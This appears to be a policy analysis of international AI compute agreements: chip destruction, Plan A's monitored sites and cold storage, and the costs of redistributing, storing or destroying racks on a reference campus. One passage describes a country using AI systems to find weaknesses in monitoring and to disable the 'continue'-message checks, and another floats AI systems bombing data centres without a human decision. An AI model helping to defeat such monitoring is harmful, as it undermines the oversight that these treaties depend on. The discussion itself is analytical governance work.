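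The remaining members could still act on their own intelligence. The draft authorises sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware. These threats would be more credible against a small country than against either of the two powers leading the coalition. In Iran, penalties did not follow quickly even though detection was quick.

Chips that a country keeps could also become more dangerous as training methods improve. The MIRI paper cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the same chips could do after five years what would take 243 times as many today. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods, and the case for keeping chips depends partly on those restrictions working.

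The draft does require removal or destruction when a country leaves. The country must give 12 months' notice, and in that time it must either put its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment under control approved by the Council or make them permanently inoperable. This would answer the objection if countries complied, but a government that is leaving to build superintelligence has the least reason to comply. Iran gave less than a month's warning before ending monitoring of its stored centrifuges. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger options that are not in the draft, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or placing data centres in third countries that could seize them.

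### Gathering chips or dispersing them

The draft requires chips to be consolidated so that inspectors have fewer places to watch, while a facility cap spreads them out. The extent of the conflict depends on the cap. A cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents would split the reference campus into nine sites. The draft's ban on splitting clusters wouldn't prevent this, because each site would still be monitored and have far more than 16 H100-equivalents. The owner would need approval for the transfers, and inspectors could probably manage nine sites.

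At a cap of 1,000, the two rules would conflict. The operator would have to divide the campus's chips among 920 sites to meet the cap, and the draft would then require it to move most of those chips back into larger facilities. An agreement with both a site cap and manageable inspections would need a cap well above 1,000.

Even with nine sites, inspectors would have to watch the links between them. The draft would let the Technical Body restrict the speed of connections between chips, or between the chips and the rest of the data centre, to separate permitted uses from training. It would also restrict research on distributed training that could take place outside monitored facilities. But methods like DiLoCo already exist, so the restriction could only slow their improvement.

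## A proposal that the United States and China each destroy a share of their chips

The MIRI draft would let countries keep their chips and have inspectors check what the chips are doing. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a simpler deal in which the United States and China would each destroy a fraction of their AI chips once AI reached some agreed level of capability. Inspectors would need to see each of those chips destroyed only once, rather than keep monitoring its use.

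Greenblatt concedes that destroying chips would probably be worse than a well-run comprehensive agreement, which would let the chips keep doing useful work, from safety research to ordinary business. But he argues that governments could enforce destruction even if they couldn't verify anything more complicated. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote a related post called "Cull the GPUs", but the group's current plan would keep most chips running under inspection.

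The AI researcher David Krueger goes further than Greenblatt in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026). He wants governments to get rid of advanced AI chips altogether, along with the factories that make them.

Greenblatt's fractions would apply to national totals, not to individual sites. If the United States spread a 90% cut evenly across its sites, the reference campus would keep 82,800 H100-equivalents and fit under the illustrative cap of 100,000. A 50% cut spread the same way would leave it with 414,000, still over the cap. But a country could leave its largest campus intact and destroy chips elsewhere, so the deal would not replace a facility cap.

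### Chips that nobody counted

Each country would need to know roughly how many chips the other started with. One critic of the proposal imagines a 90% cut in a country where 5% of the chips were never counted. The country would keep the 10% it is allowed plus the uncounted 5%, so it would have 15% of its original stock, 50% more than intended.

That sum assumes that the agreement sets the country's allowance at a tenth of its true total. If the 90% applies only to counted chips, the country destroys 90% of 95%, which is 85.5%, and 14.5% remains. In general, if d is the fraction to be destroyed and u is the uncounted share of the true stock:

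share remaining = (1 − d)(1 − u) + u = 1 − d(1 − u)

| Agreed cut | Left if every chip is counted | Left if 1.5% are uncounted | Left if 5% are uncounted | Left if 33% are uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 75.4% | 76.3% | 83.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50.8% | 52.5% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 11.4% | 14.5% | 40% |

Deep cuts require a much more accurate count of chips than shallow ones. If 5% of a country's chips are uncounted, it keeps 5% more chips than intended after a 50% cut, but 45% more after a 90% cut. To keep the surplus below a tenth of the intended stock, inspectors could miss 10% of the chips before a 50% cut, but only about 1.1% before a 90% cut.

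The same percentage also represents far more computing capacity for the United States than for China. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Suppose American companies owned 80%. If the United States hid 5% of its chips, it would be hiding 4% of the world's capacity, nearly as much as China's entire share. If China hid 5%, it would be hiding about 0.25%. China would therefore have more reason to insist on an exact count. It might also object that equal percentage cuts would preserve an American lead of about 16 to 1.

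Krueger expects that any such effort is "bound to miss something". He suggests that governments pay people who hand over unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above the market price. This might bring in chips from smugglers and small companies, but it wouldn't tempt a government that was hiding chips.

### Estimating another country's stock

Greenblatt thinks intelligence agencies could probably estimate the other side's stock to within 5%, which he considers enough for a minimal deal. He doesn't expect countries to start hiding chips until late, so ordinary business records should exist for most chips. Governments could also help by demonstrating their own holdings during the talks.

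His critic calls this plausible but doubts that either country's agencies will do better than independent researchers in the next few years. China might also reasonably distrust chip production records supplied by American manufacturers, especially if negotiators had little time to check them.

Outside estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who was in charge of American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated about 750,000. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* explains the calculation: Huawei had obtained more than 2 million logic dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer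 TSMC, each Ascend 910C needs two, and about three-quarters of the finished chips work. SemiAnalysis forecast 805,000 Ascends for 2025 and 300,000 for 2026. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), a summary of that forecast, criticises SemiAnalysis for giving no range of uncertainty.

Kessler gave a year's production capacity, while the think tank counted what Huawei could assemble from a stockpile. Even so, the gap is large relative to China's stock of chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* rates a 910C at about 0.77 H100-equivalents, so 600,000 of them would add some 460,000. If China owned just over 5% of a world total of some 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, its entire stock was around 800,000, and the disagreement over one year of Huawei's output was more than half that size.

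Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The gap of about $3 billion would buy about 120,000 H100s at $25,000 each, or 15% of China's stock.

The United States could still accept a rough count of Huawei's chips if it mainly wanted to be sure that China couldn't overtake it. The Wire China cites an estimate by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations that 800,000 Ascend 910Cs would equal 5.3% of the processing power Nvidia produced in 2025. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put Huawei's output even lower, at less than 4% of Nvidia's for 2026 and perhaps 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028,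 it would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia.

Nvidia's chips are easier to count, but public estimates are still not accurate to 5%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence intervals that mostly extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. If a country's true stock were 1.5 times the estimate, a third of its chips would be uncounted, as in the last column of the table. Epoch AI is most confident about its Nvidia estimates, but even there, its range for sales of H100s and the similar H200s in early 2024 runs from 15% below the central estimate to 18% above. Adding up many quarters may cancel out some of these errors, but a wrong assumption about prices would affect every quarter.

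Governments can do better than this because they can demand sales ledgers and customs records, but it is unclear whether they already have. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to count China's chips from outside, can only express the hope that the American government secretly keeps a credible estimate.

Analysts can also count chips at the sites that hold them. Epoch AI said in September 2026 that it tracked 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one site the group tracks, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate is based on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures. The illustrative cap would not affect that site for now, but Greenblatt's deal would reduce China's total stock of chips, which includes those at the site.

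The count could be much more accurate if both governments cooperated. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and the rest could be traced through the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox likewise report that large data centres, which a country could declare, hold about 99% of the capacity relevant to AI. Greenblatt's 5% therefore looks achievable if the companies share their records, but optimistic if agencies have to work without them. Missing 1.5% would be harmless in a 50% cut, but slightly too much in a 90% cut by the standard of a one-tenth surplus.

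A separate problem is that companies can rent chips instead of owning them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* argues that researchers have a reasonably good idea of how many chips China physically acquires, but don't know how much capacity Chinese companies rent from foreign providers. If the agreement counted chips by owner, chips in American data centres would fall under the American quota whoever used them. But after the cut, both Chinese and American companies could rent from providers in countries that hadn't signed.

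### How long a cut lasts

Suppose the stock of chips multiplies by a factor g each year. Destroying a fraction d returns it to a size it last had some time ago:

setback = ln(1/(1 − d)) / ln(g) years

Epoch AI's latest figure for g, from November 2026, is 2.6. The capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown at nearly the same rate, about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

If the factories carried on as though nothing had happened, the stock would recover faster than the setback suggests. After t years they would have added gᵗ − 1 times the original stock. The old level returns when these additions equal the fraction destroyed:

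time to recover = ln(1 + d) / ln(g) years

| Cut | How far back the stock falls | Time until it regains its old size |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.6 months | 2.8 months |
| 50% | 8.7 months | 5.1 months |
| 90% | 29 months | 8.1 months |

These figures assume that production continues unchanged and that each country still receives its usual share of new chips. A 90% cut would return the stock to its level of 29 months earlier, but factories would need only eight months to replace the lost chips because they now make them much faster than they did then. Even if both countries destroyed all their chips, they would be back at the old level in less than nine months.

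By then the stock would have grown further without the cut, so some delay would remain, but it would shrink quickly. A year after a 90% cut, the stock would be about five months behind where it would otherwise have been, and after two years, less than two months behind.

Production therefore affects how long the cut lasts much more than uncounted chips do. If inspectors missed 5% of the stock before a 90% cut, the country would regain its old level about nine days earlier. Freezing factory output at its current rate would extend the recovery from eight months to 11, and halting it would prevent any recovery until production resumed. The INF Treaty avoided this problem by banning new missiles as well as requiring the destruction of existing ones.

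Krueger includes the factories for a similar reason. He points out that TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, which uses lenses from Zeiss in Germany. A few friendly governments could therefore stop most production. He leaves open whether TSMC, which also makes chips for phones, would have to close entirely. China would also have to stop its own factories, because otherwise Huawei's share of world output, now small, would become large.

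The timing of Greenblatt's deal is another weakness. If governments waited for a certain level of AI capability before destroying chips, people could use all the chips until then, but the stock would keep growing. At the current rate, it will be ten times larger in 29 months. A 90% cut then would leave the two countries with as much computing capacity as they have now, and better training methods might let them do more with it. Krueger warns that dismantling the supply chain becomes less effective over time, as chips and the knowledge of how to make them spread.

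### The value of what would be destroyed

Some readers of Greenblatt's proposal saw START and New START, the treaties that reduced American and Soviet (later Russian) long-range nuclear weapons, as possible models. One objected that warheads beyond those needed for deterrence do nothing for the economy, unless someone dilutes their uranium for use in power plants, while even a very old GPU can do useful civilian work. The reply was that the difference matters, but the treaties can still teach something to people who don't know them. This doesn't reduce the loss of useful civilian computing, which Greenblatt had conceded from the outset.

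Larger cuts would require destroying newer chips. If a country's capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, and ignoring chips that have already worn out, it could cut capacity by 25% by destroying only chips more than about 17 months old. A 50% cut would have to include chips that were nine months old, and a 90% cut would have to include nearly everything except the last few weeks' deliveries.

Past generations of AI chips have been used to train the most advanced models for roughly four years, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*. Exempting older chips would protect much civilian work, but it would also leave in place hardware that could still train a dangerous model.

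Much of the loss could fall on people who have nothing to do with advanced AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, although their share may grow. If they used 40% of a country's chips, a 50% cut in the national stock might not affect them, because they could outbid other users for what was left. Hospitals, universities and smaller companies would lose access while the largest training runs continued. A moderate cut would need rules about whose chips to destroy, or about what the remaining ones could do, so inspectors would still have to monitor how people used chips.

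Krueger argues that consumers would give up little except AI itself if hardware went back a decade, because phones and laptops have hardly improved in recent years. Critics answer that medicine, finance and scientific research depend on computing. Most of that computing runs on ordinary processors, which Krueger doesn't propose to destroy, but he says little about researchers who need accelerators for their own work.

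The direct cost is easier to estimate. For the reference campus, a 90% cut would mean destroying 4,140 racks, worth about $16.6 billion at $4 million each. If production continued unchanged, that loss would average about $2 billion for each month the stock took to recover. Krueger suggests that governments compensate the companies, which would shift the cost to taxpayers.

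## Reserve stocks and conditional destruction in AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. It recommends this policy, called Plan A, which would let the two countries build thousands of times more chips. Greenblatt, who suggested that each country destroy part of its chips, is also one of the six authors. They don't expect governments to adopt Plan A, but they try to predict what would happen if governments did.

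Plan A would put almost all AI chips in sites that both governments can monitor, so the reference campus would not have to shrink. The two countries would destroy chips only if the deal collapsed. Each would then fall back on a smaller reserve, which Plan A calls "cold storage".

### Monitored sites in place of a cap

The agreement begins with new chips. Because so few companies design and make AI chips, the two governments could order them all to sell only to licensed customers, and both could send auditors to check. Astral Codex Ten explains that the governments would also trace existing chips and move them to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which the other country's auditors could inspect.

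Optical taps would copy the data passing through a site. The inspecting country could then rerun some of the recorded work on a server it trusts, using approved models and software. If the results didn't match, the operator must have run something else. Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to get ready. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) lists one unfinished part, the equipment that would restrict existing data centres to running finished models.

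AI 2040: Plan A supports growth in computing capacity on the grounds that it is a safer source of progress than better algorithms. An algorithm can leak to a secret project, while inspectors can count and guard chips. Extra chips would let developers choose safer but less efficient designs, such as models that reason in text people can read and check. Growth would also make a hidden stock of 100,000 chips less useful, since everyone else would have so many more.

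One author puts the chance of a very good future at 95% if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years and follow the path in the scenario, 50% if they simply impose harsh caps on computing for ten years, and 20% with no slowdown. The comparison is generous to Plan A because the first figure assumes good execution. The same author cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years.

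### How growth makes a collapse more dangerous

The deal is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the plan would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. If the deal failed after years of building data centres, the explosion could take much less than a year.

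Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* works out how much less. Forethought, a research group, takes two figures from the AI Futures Project. The world's computing capacity would grow about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster:

speed-up = 5ⁿ, where n is the number of tenfold increases

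| Deal collapses at the start of | Computing capacity (2030 = 1) | Speed-up | Time for an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 | 25 times | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 times | 14 hours |

The last row is quite uncertain because the plan gives a range for the growth rate from 2034 to 2040. Capacity in 2040 would be 2,500 to 40,000 times that of 2030, and the explosion would take between about five hours and a day and a half. But the deal could fail well before 2040. If the 50% risk of breakdown is spread evenly over ten years, the deal has about a one-in-four chance of failing by 2033.

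Software adds to the problem. Under Plan A, researchers would publish new algorithms, and the participating countries would ban the use of those they considered dangerous. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned algorithms at once.

### Data centres within the rival's reach

*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", named after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. The chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other country to keep running. If China found that the United States had broken the deal, it could stop sending the messages and attack the sites in Mongolia. The United States could do the same to the Chinese sites in Canada if China broke it.

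AI 2040: Plan A suggests that bombing might not be necessary. The United States couldn't defend data centres in Mongolia against China, but it could wreck them as it left so that China couldn't use them. China would have the same reason to wreck its sites in Canada. If the sites were further from the rival, the two countries might fight over them, one side might capture and hold them, or neither might bother to destroy them.

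Each side would also have to be able to destroy the other's chip factories. In 2032 the world's computing capacity would be growing about fivefold a year. If the countries then destroyed every data centre but left the chip factories running, they could replace the entire 2030 stock in two or three days. Plan A therefore confines chip factories and robots to special economic zones that the rival could easily destroy. Forethought points out that robots will be doing much of the world's work by then, so destroying the zones would destroy most of the physical economy.

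### What each country would keep

Cold storage would be outside the rival's reach. Its purpose is to let both countries return to roughly the balance they had before the deal, so that neither loses by having joined. According to Forethought, the reserve would match the shares of computing capacity that countries held before the deal, and these differ greatly from the shares they would hold in 2040. If the reserve were also as large as the world's whole stock at the start of 2030, the figures would be:

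| World stock in 2030 = 100 | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity in 2040 | 350,000 | 200,000 | 450,000 |
| Cold storage | 80 | 8 | 12 |

That reserve would be tiny compared with what the countries had destroyed, but still enormous by today's standards. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will reach nearly 700 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2030, and the American share would equal about 660 reference campuses. The reserve might also be enough to restart the original race, since the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence to arrive in 2030 without a deal. One author describes the reserve as a "less scary" amount of computing in proportion to the earlier balance, so it may be smaller than the whole 2030 stock. A smaller reserve would slow a renewed race, but each country would also lose more by destroying the rest.

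Iran had to keep its centrifuges above a cap in storage, unused, while its nuclear agreement lasted. Under Plan A, by contrast, a country would keep its reserve to use when the agreement ended. Until then, seals and cameras could show that nobody had used the reserve or secretly added to it. They could do little after the agreement ended, but they would no longer be needed.

Each country would also care how quickly the other could start its reserve. If American racks were already connected to power and cooling while Chinese ones were in a warehouse, the United States would gain weeks or months at the most dangerous moment. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on the condition of the reserves as well as their size. They would also need a rule for replacing old chips, because hardware stored in 2029 would be badly outdated by 2040. One author suggests adding safer equipment over time,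 such as chips with a particular model built permanently into the circuits, which could run no other model.

Hidden chips would matter far more after a collapse than before it. Returning to the 2030 stock would mean a 99% cut in 2033 and a 99.99% cut in 2040. To keep hidden chips below a tenth of the reserve, the standard used above for Greenblatt's proposal, inspectors could miss only about 0.1% of all chips in 2033 and 0.001% in 2040. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that a well-run Chinese project could secretly divert about 0.5% of the world's computing capacity. In 2033, that would be half the world's reserve and six times China's share of it.

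Destroying accelerators also couldn't undo what China had learned. Forethought worries that if the deal failed, China would have the best algorithms, which Plan A makes public, and most likely the best chip technology. China would be back to a tenth of American computing capacity, but it would know more about how to use and expand that capacity.

### Whether either country would do it

For the threat to work, a country would have to detect a violation, destroy the sites and be willing to accept the consequences, all within days or even hours. Forethought doubts each of these conditions would be met. The MIRI draft allows six days for answering an accusation, which would be far too long because, by the figures above, an intelligence explosion in 2040 would be over on the first day.

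A country planning to break the deal could prepare by using millions of AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring, secretly disabling the mechanism that checks for "continue" messages, and copying its improved models to another location before the attack. It might also fly in troops to protect its data centres. Forethought suggests giving AI systems everywhere safeguards that stop them from helping to defeat the monitoring, and banning countries from having military forces near their own data centres abroad.

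A third strong player would make the threat harder to organise. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres near the United States and some near China, the United States could destroy only part of Europe's capacity and would have to rely on China to destroy the rest. The United States couldn't stop Europe and China if they broke the deal together.

Forethought's main concern is whether a country would be willing to attack if the other cheated. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each country from attacking. In Plan A, the same fear would protect the country that broke the rules. If the United States cheated, China could attack the American sites in Mongolia and lose its own in Canada, or leave them alone and join the race. If it attacked, China would lose most of its economy and be left with a tenth as much computing capacity as the United States, instead of more than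 half as much. The United States might also already have better models stored somewhere safe.

Plan A's argument about wrecking sites on the way out explains why the United States would destroy its data centres once Chinese forces were coming, but not why China would send them. China would have to believe that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion was worse than losing most of its industry, and keep believing this through changes of leadership and public mood. Forethought also expects heavy pressure from business, noting that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips when much less money was at stake.

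Withholding the "continue" messages would be a milder first step, because the chips would survive and both countries could switch them back on if the alarm proved false. Having this option might make a government more willing to act on incomplete evidence. But it would work only if the other side hadn't already disabled the mechanism.

Forethought's possible remedy is for governments to program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without waiting for a human decision. That would prevent hesitation, but a false alarm could destroy both countries' data centres before anyone had checked it.

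### Disputes short of destruction

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critical review, argues that the plan covers only half of what a deal needs, because it details how each country could monitor and destroy the other's computing but includes almost nothing on how they would decide what to forbid.

The review's main example comes from the scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, while American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and "yell at each other" until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The reviewer objects that agreements normally set rules for settling such disputes, and that a government about to put its economy within a rival's reach would want to know those rules first. The reviewer also doubts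 that the lack of such rules is an accident, because any tie-breaking procedure acceptable to one country would probably be unacceptable to the other.

One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and thought it had made the best choice. The author invited better proposals and argued that even without a procedure, open research and the threat of destruction would significantly improve on the present situation. That may be true once the deal exists. The reviewer answered that the lack of structure could keep governments from signing it.

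The reviewer also pointed out that a country might trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by destroying both countries' data centres. Forethought has the opposite worry, that China would lose by doing so. Which is right depends on what else each economy relies on at the time, but a government would have to consider the risk before signing in either case. An erratic leader might also use the threat in an unrelated dispute.

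Another advantage of nuclear deterrence is that radar can detect a missile launch. The reviewer compares the start of an intelligence explosion to a launch that only a panel of quarrelling experts could confirm. Plan A's monitoring might produce clearer evidence, for example if a site ran software that wasn't on the approved list. But the evidence would be much less clear if a country broke the deal at a hidden site, or if the two countries disagreed about whether a new method was dangerous.

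### Growing more slowly instead

Both problems would be smaller if the countries built fewer chips. Forethought leans towards an alternative in which governments ban new data centres and chip factories at the start and let AI improve slowly through better software. A collapse would be less dangerous because there would be no huge new stock of chips. The main drawbacks are that developers would have less spare computing power for safer designs, and that new algorithms could leak to secret projects.

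A staff member of Lightcone, which worked on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, proposed something similar in the discussion after the scenario's launch. Governments would heavily restrict the chip supply and let research continue, which the staff member thinks could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The AI Futures Project considers this version, known as Plan A*, a serious competitor to Plan A, which it presents only as the least bad plan it knows of.

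Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer. Its argument for starting with software is that this choice would be easier to reverse. Governments that restricted hardware first could still build more if they found they needed it, though this would take time. If they instead built the hardware first and found that they couldn't monitor or destroy it quickly enough, they would have to scrap valuable data centres and factories, which the owners would strongly resist.

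## The three routes compared on one gigawatt campus

No government has tried any of the AI proposals, so the best evidence on what happens to surplus equipment comes from the three older agreements:

| | JCPOA | CFE Treaty | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item counted | centrifuges | tanks and four other classes of weapon | missiles and their launchers |
| What went with it | gas pipework and frequency inverters, plus cabling and pumps at Fordow | gun, turret and hull, as one vehicle | launch mechanisms, canisters, shelters and foundations |
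| What the owner kept | the removed machines, in storage | engines and radios, and some intact tanks within its limit | warhead devices and guidance elements |
| Who watched | the IAEA, with seals and cameras | other members, usually at the start and end of each batch | the other country, from the count to the fire |
| Reinstallation time | about two months for one or two cascades | never for scrapped tanks, 42 days' notice for stored ones | never for destroyed missiles, about a decade to develop a new one |
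| When the agreement failed | Iran reinstalled its best machines and the IAEA lost count | scrapped tanks stayed scrapped, but nobody could check the depots | the old missiles were gone, but Russia had a new one |

Iran could reinstall centrifuges about as fast as the other parties could formally respond. Israel Hayom (2021) reported that the first of the three cascades Iran announced to the IAEA in December 2020 was enriching uranium 59 days later. Under the dispute procedure that the UN Security Council (2015) endorsed, a complaint could take 35 days to pass through committees and ministers and another 30 at the Security Council before the old sanctions returned. An agreement on stored chips would need reinstallation to take much longer than its dispute procedure.

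### The excess on each route

The reference campus has to give up 4,045 racks, which hold 291,240 accelerators. Working out what each route would involve takes some further assumptions:

| Label | Assumption |
|---|---|
| A | A rack costs $4 million, so the excess cost $16.2 billion |
| B | Each new site or store has two inspectors on duty day and night, which takes ten people |
| C | A new site takes 16 months to build |
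| D | Each row of stored racks has a 1.2-metre aisle in front of it |
| E | A shipping container can carry 26 tonnes |
| F | Crews destroy 20 racks per working day, about twice the pace at which Cray removed Titan's cabinets |
| G | Destruction takes 20 inspectors, for testing, escorting and watching the shredder |
| H | The agreement lasts ten years |

| | Redistribution | Storage under seal | Verified destruction |
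|---|---|---|---|
| New places to watch | 8 sites | 1 store | 1 shredding line |
| Time to finish | about 16 months | 5 weeks to 6 months | about 9 months |
| Seals or records | 8 site registers | 213 container seals or 8,090 door seals | 4,045 certificates |
| Extra inspectors | 80 | 10 | 20, for 9 months |
| Inspector-years over the agreement | about 700 | about 100 | 15 |
| Cost to the owner, apart from lost use | about $6.5 billion for buildings | $1.9 to $2.9 billion a year for five years | up to $16.2 billion at once |
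| Time to restore the full campus | none, if fast links join the sites | 3 to 6 months in intact halls | the same, plus delivery of new racks |

**Redistribution.** A site at the cap would be slightly smaller than one of the eight buildings at Abilene. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that the first building took about 16 months from land clearing to operation, and that each building cost $3.9 billion, including its 50,000 chips. Subtracting $4 million for each of a building's roughly 690 racks leaves about $1.6 million per rack for the building, power, cooling and outside network. Rehousing 4,045 racks at that rate would cost $6.5 billion, or 40% of the cost of the racks. This figure is rough because the rack price is assumed and the total cost per building is estimated.

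Existing sites have room for few of the accelerators that would have to move. Epoch AI's timeline includes about a dozen operating sites below the illustrative cap. Together they could take another 400,000 H100-equivalents before each reached the cap, if they had the power and liquid cooling. The campuses above the cap exceed it by about 8 million H100-equivalents in total, so their owners would need around 80 more sites as large as the cap allows. They would compete for the same builders, transformers and grid connections.

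Inspectors could visit the eight new sites monthly instead of living there, which would add 96 visits a year for one campus. Under the INF Treaty, American teams made about 145 visits a year to all Soviet sites combined.

**Storage.** Supermicro lists its similar GB200 rack as 60 centimetres wide and 107 centimetres deep, so the store would need about 5,500 square metres, including aisles. Sealing the front and back of every rack would take 8,090 seals. RDP's *GB300 NVL72* (2026) gives the rack's weight as 1.36 tonnes, so a container could carry 19 racks and 213 containers would hold them all. One seal on a container would protect up to 1,368 accelerators. But opening a container for one spare would break the seal on all 19 racks, so the owner should keep spares separately.

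Ten inspectors would be a small team compared with the 130 to 150 designated inspectors Iran agreed to accept under its nuclear agreement. However, those inspectors covered all of Iran's nuclear sites and were not all there at once.

The full reinstallation time overstates the warning that storage provides, because the owner could use some racks before the last one was installed. Epoch AI judged three months long enough to fill Abilene's first building. The excess would fill nearly six such buildings, so crews working in all of them at once would also need about three months, while a single crew would need 17 months. For another Stargate site, Epoch AI (2026) allows six months after construction for installation and commissioning. With all the crews working at an even pace, the campus would reach twice its permitted capacity in less than two weeks.

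**Destruction.** At 20 racks a day, the crews would handle 360 trays and 1,440 accelerators daily. If each tray takes an hour to remove, this would require 45 technicians. The owner could get one certificate for each day's batch, for a total of 203, but one per rack seems better because inspectors would test and seal the accelerators rack by rack, and a dispute over one rack wouldn't hold up the other 19 in the batch.

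The owner could buy the same racks again if the agreement let factories keep making them. By Epoch AI's counts, the world had 15 million to 20 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025. If that stock grew 2.6-fold in 2026, factories added 24 million to 32 million during the year. At that average rate, they would take 8 to 11 days to make as much computing capacity as the owner would destroy at this campus. Other customers have already ordered most of that output, but a government that wanted its campus back could have the owner's order filled first.

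### Two assumptions that change the result

The pace of destruction sets the shortest workable deadline. At 10 racks a day, the work would take 19 months. With 100 technicians removing trays, as in the earlier estimate for clearing the halls, the pace could reach 44 racks a day and the work could finish in a little over four months, if the inspectors could test racks that fast.

The cost of destruction compared with storage depends on how quickly the chips lose value. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, collected second-hand prices for two older Nvidia chips and fitted this curve to them:

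price after t months = launch price × e^(−(t/τ)^β)

Here τ sets how long the price holds up and β how sharply the fall speeds up. For the V100, from 2018, they found τ = 48.3 and β = 2.43. For the A100, from 2020, they found 61.7 and 4.66. By March 2026 the V100 had lost 99% of its launch price and the A100 84%. If the excess racks followed the same curves, they would be worth:

| Time in storage | Meta's 5.5-year schedule | V100 curve | A100 curve |
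|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $10.3 billion | $13.5 billion | $16.0 billion |
| 5 years | $1.5 billion | $3.0 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 10 years | nothing | almost nothing | almost nothing |

The two-year figures for the curves are weak because Cao and colleagues had no prices from the chips' first three years. The bottom row is more useful. Under a ten-year agreement, an owner who expected a normal market would lose about as much by storing the racks as by destroying them, but under a five-year agreement, storing them would save $1.5 to $6.7 billion.

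Investors disagree about how fast current chips will lose value. Fortune (2025) reports investor Michael Burry's estimate that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The research firm Alpine Macro replied that demand for older chips is strong and that better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it originally was. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a working chip can become worthless if its electricity and cooling cost more than anyone will pay for its output.

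The H100 was nowhere near that point in late 2026. Its rental price had risen nearly 60% in a year, according to *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報. The article adds that tight credit may explain part of the rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* says that before late 2025 most observers had expected the rental price to drop considerably.

Rents also show that lost resale value is the smaller part of the owner's cost. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts a B300 at $10.85 an hour. Even at half that rate, to allow for long contracts and idle time, 291,240 B300s would bring in about $14 billion a year. The owner loses this income if it stores or destroys the accelerators. If it moves them, it loses the income only until the new sites open, but a 16-month wait would still cost about $18 billion. Owners would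 therefore press for a deadline that let them keep the racks running until the new sites were ready.

### The emptied halls

Because factories could replace the chips so quickly, the state of the halls may do more than the fate of the chips to determine how soon the campus could return to full size. Abilene gives some idea of the times involved:

| What the owner does | Likely time to refill the halls |
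|---|---|
| Leaves power, cooling and network equipment in place | 3 to 6 months |
| Removes the cooling and power equipment | 8 to 10 months |
| Converts the halls to ordinary servers | probably 8 to 10 months, plus the time to clear them |
| Also gives up the grid connection | possibly more than 4 years |

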